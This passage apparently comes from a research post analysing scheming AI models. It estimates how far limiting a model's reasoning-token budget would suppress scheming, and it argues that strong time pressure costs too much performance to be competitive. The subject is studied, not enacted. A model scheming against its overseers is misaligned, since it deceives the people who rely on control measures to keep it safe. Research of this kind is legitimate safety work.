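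The exchange rate gives a rough estimate of how much time pressure would reduce performance. Under the same assumptions as before, spending 100 tokens on scheming would lower performance by a full point only if the whole budget were about 360 tokens. Cutting the budget from 10,000 tokens to 360 would lower the performance of a model that doesn't scheme by about 10 points. This supports Hubinger's view that strong time pressure is uncompetitive, at least on tasks where longer reasoning helps.
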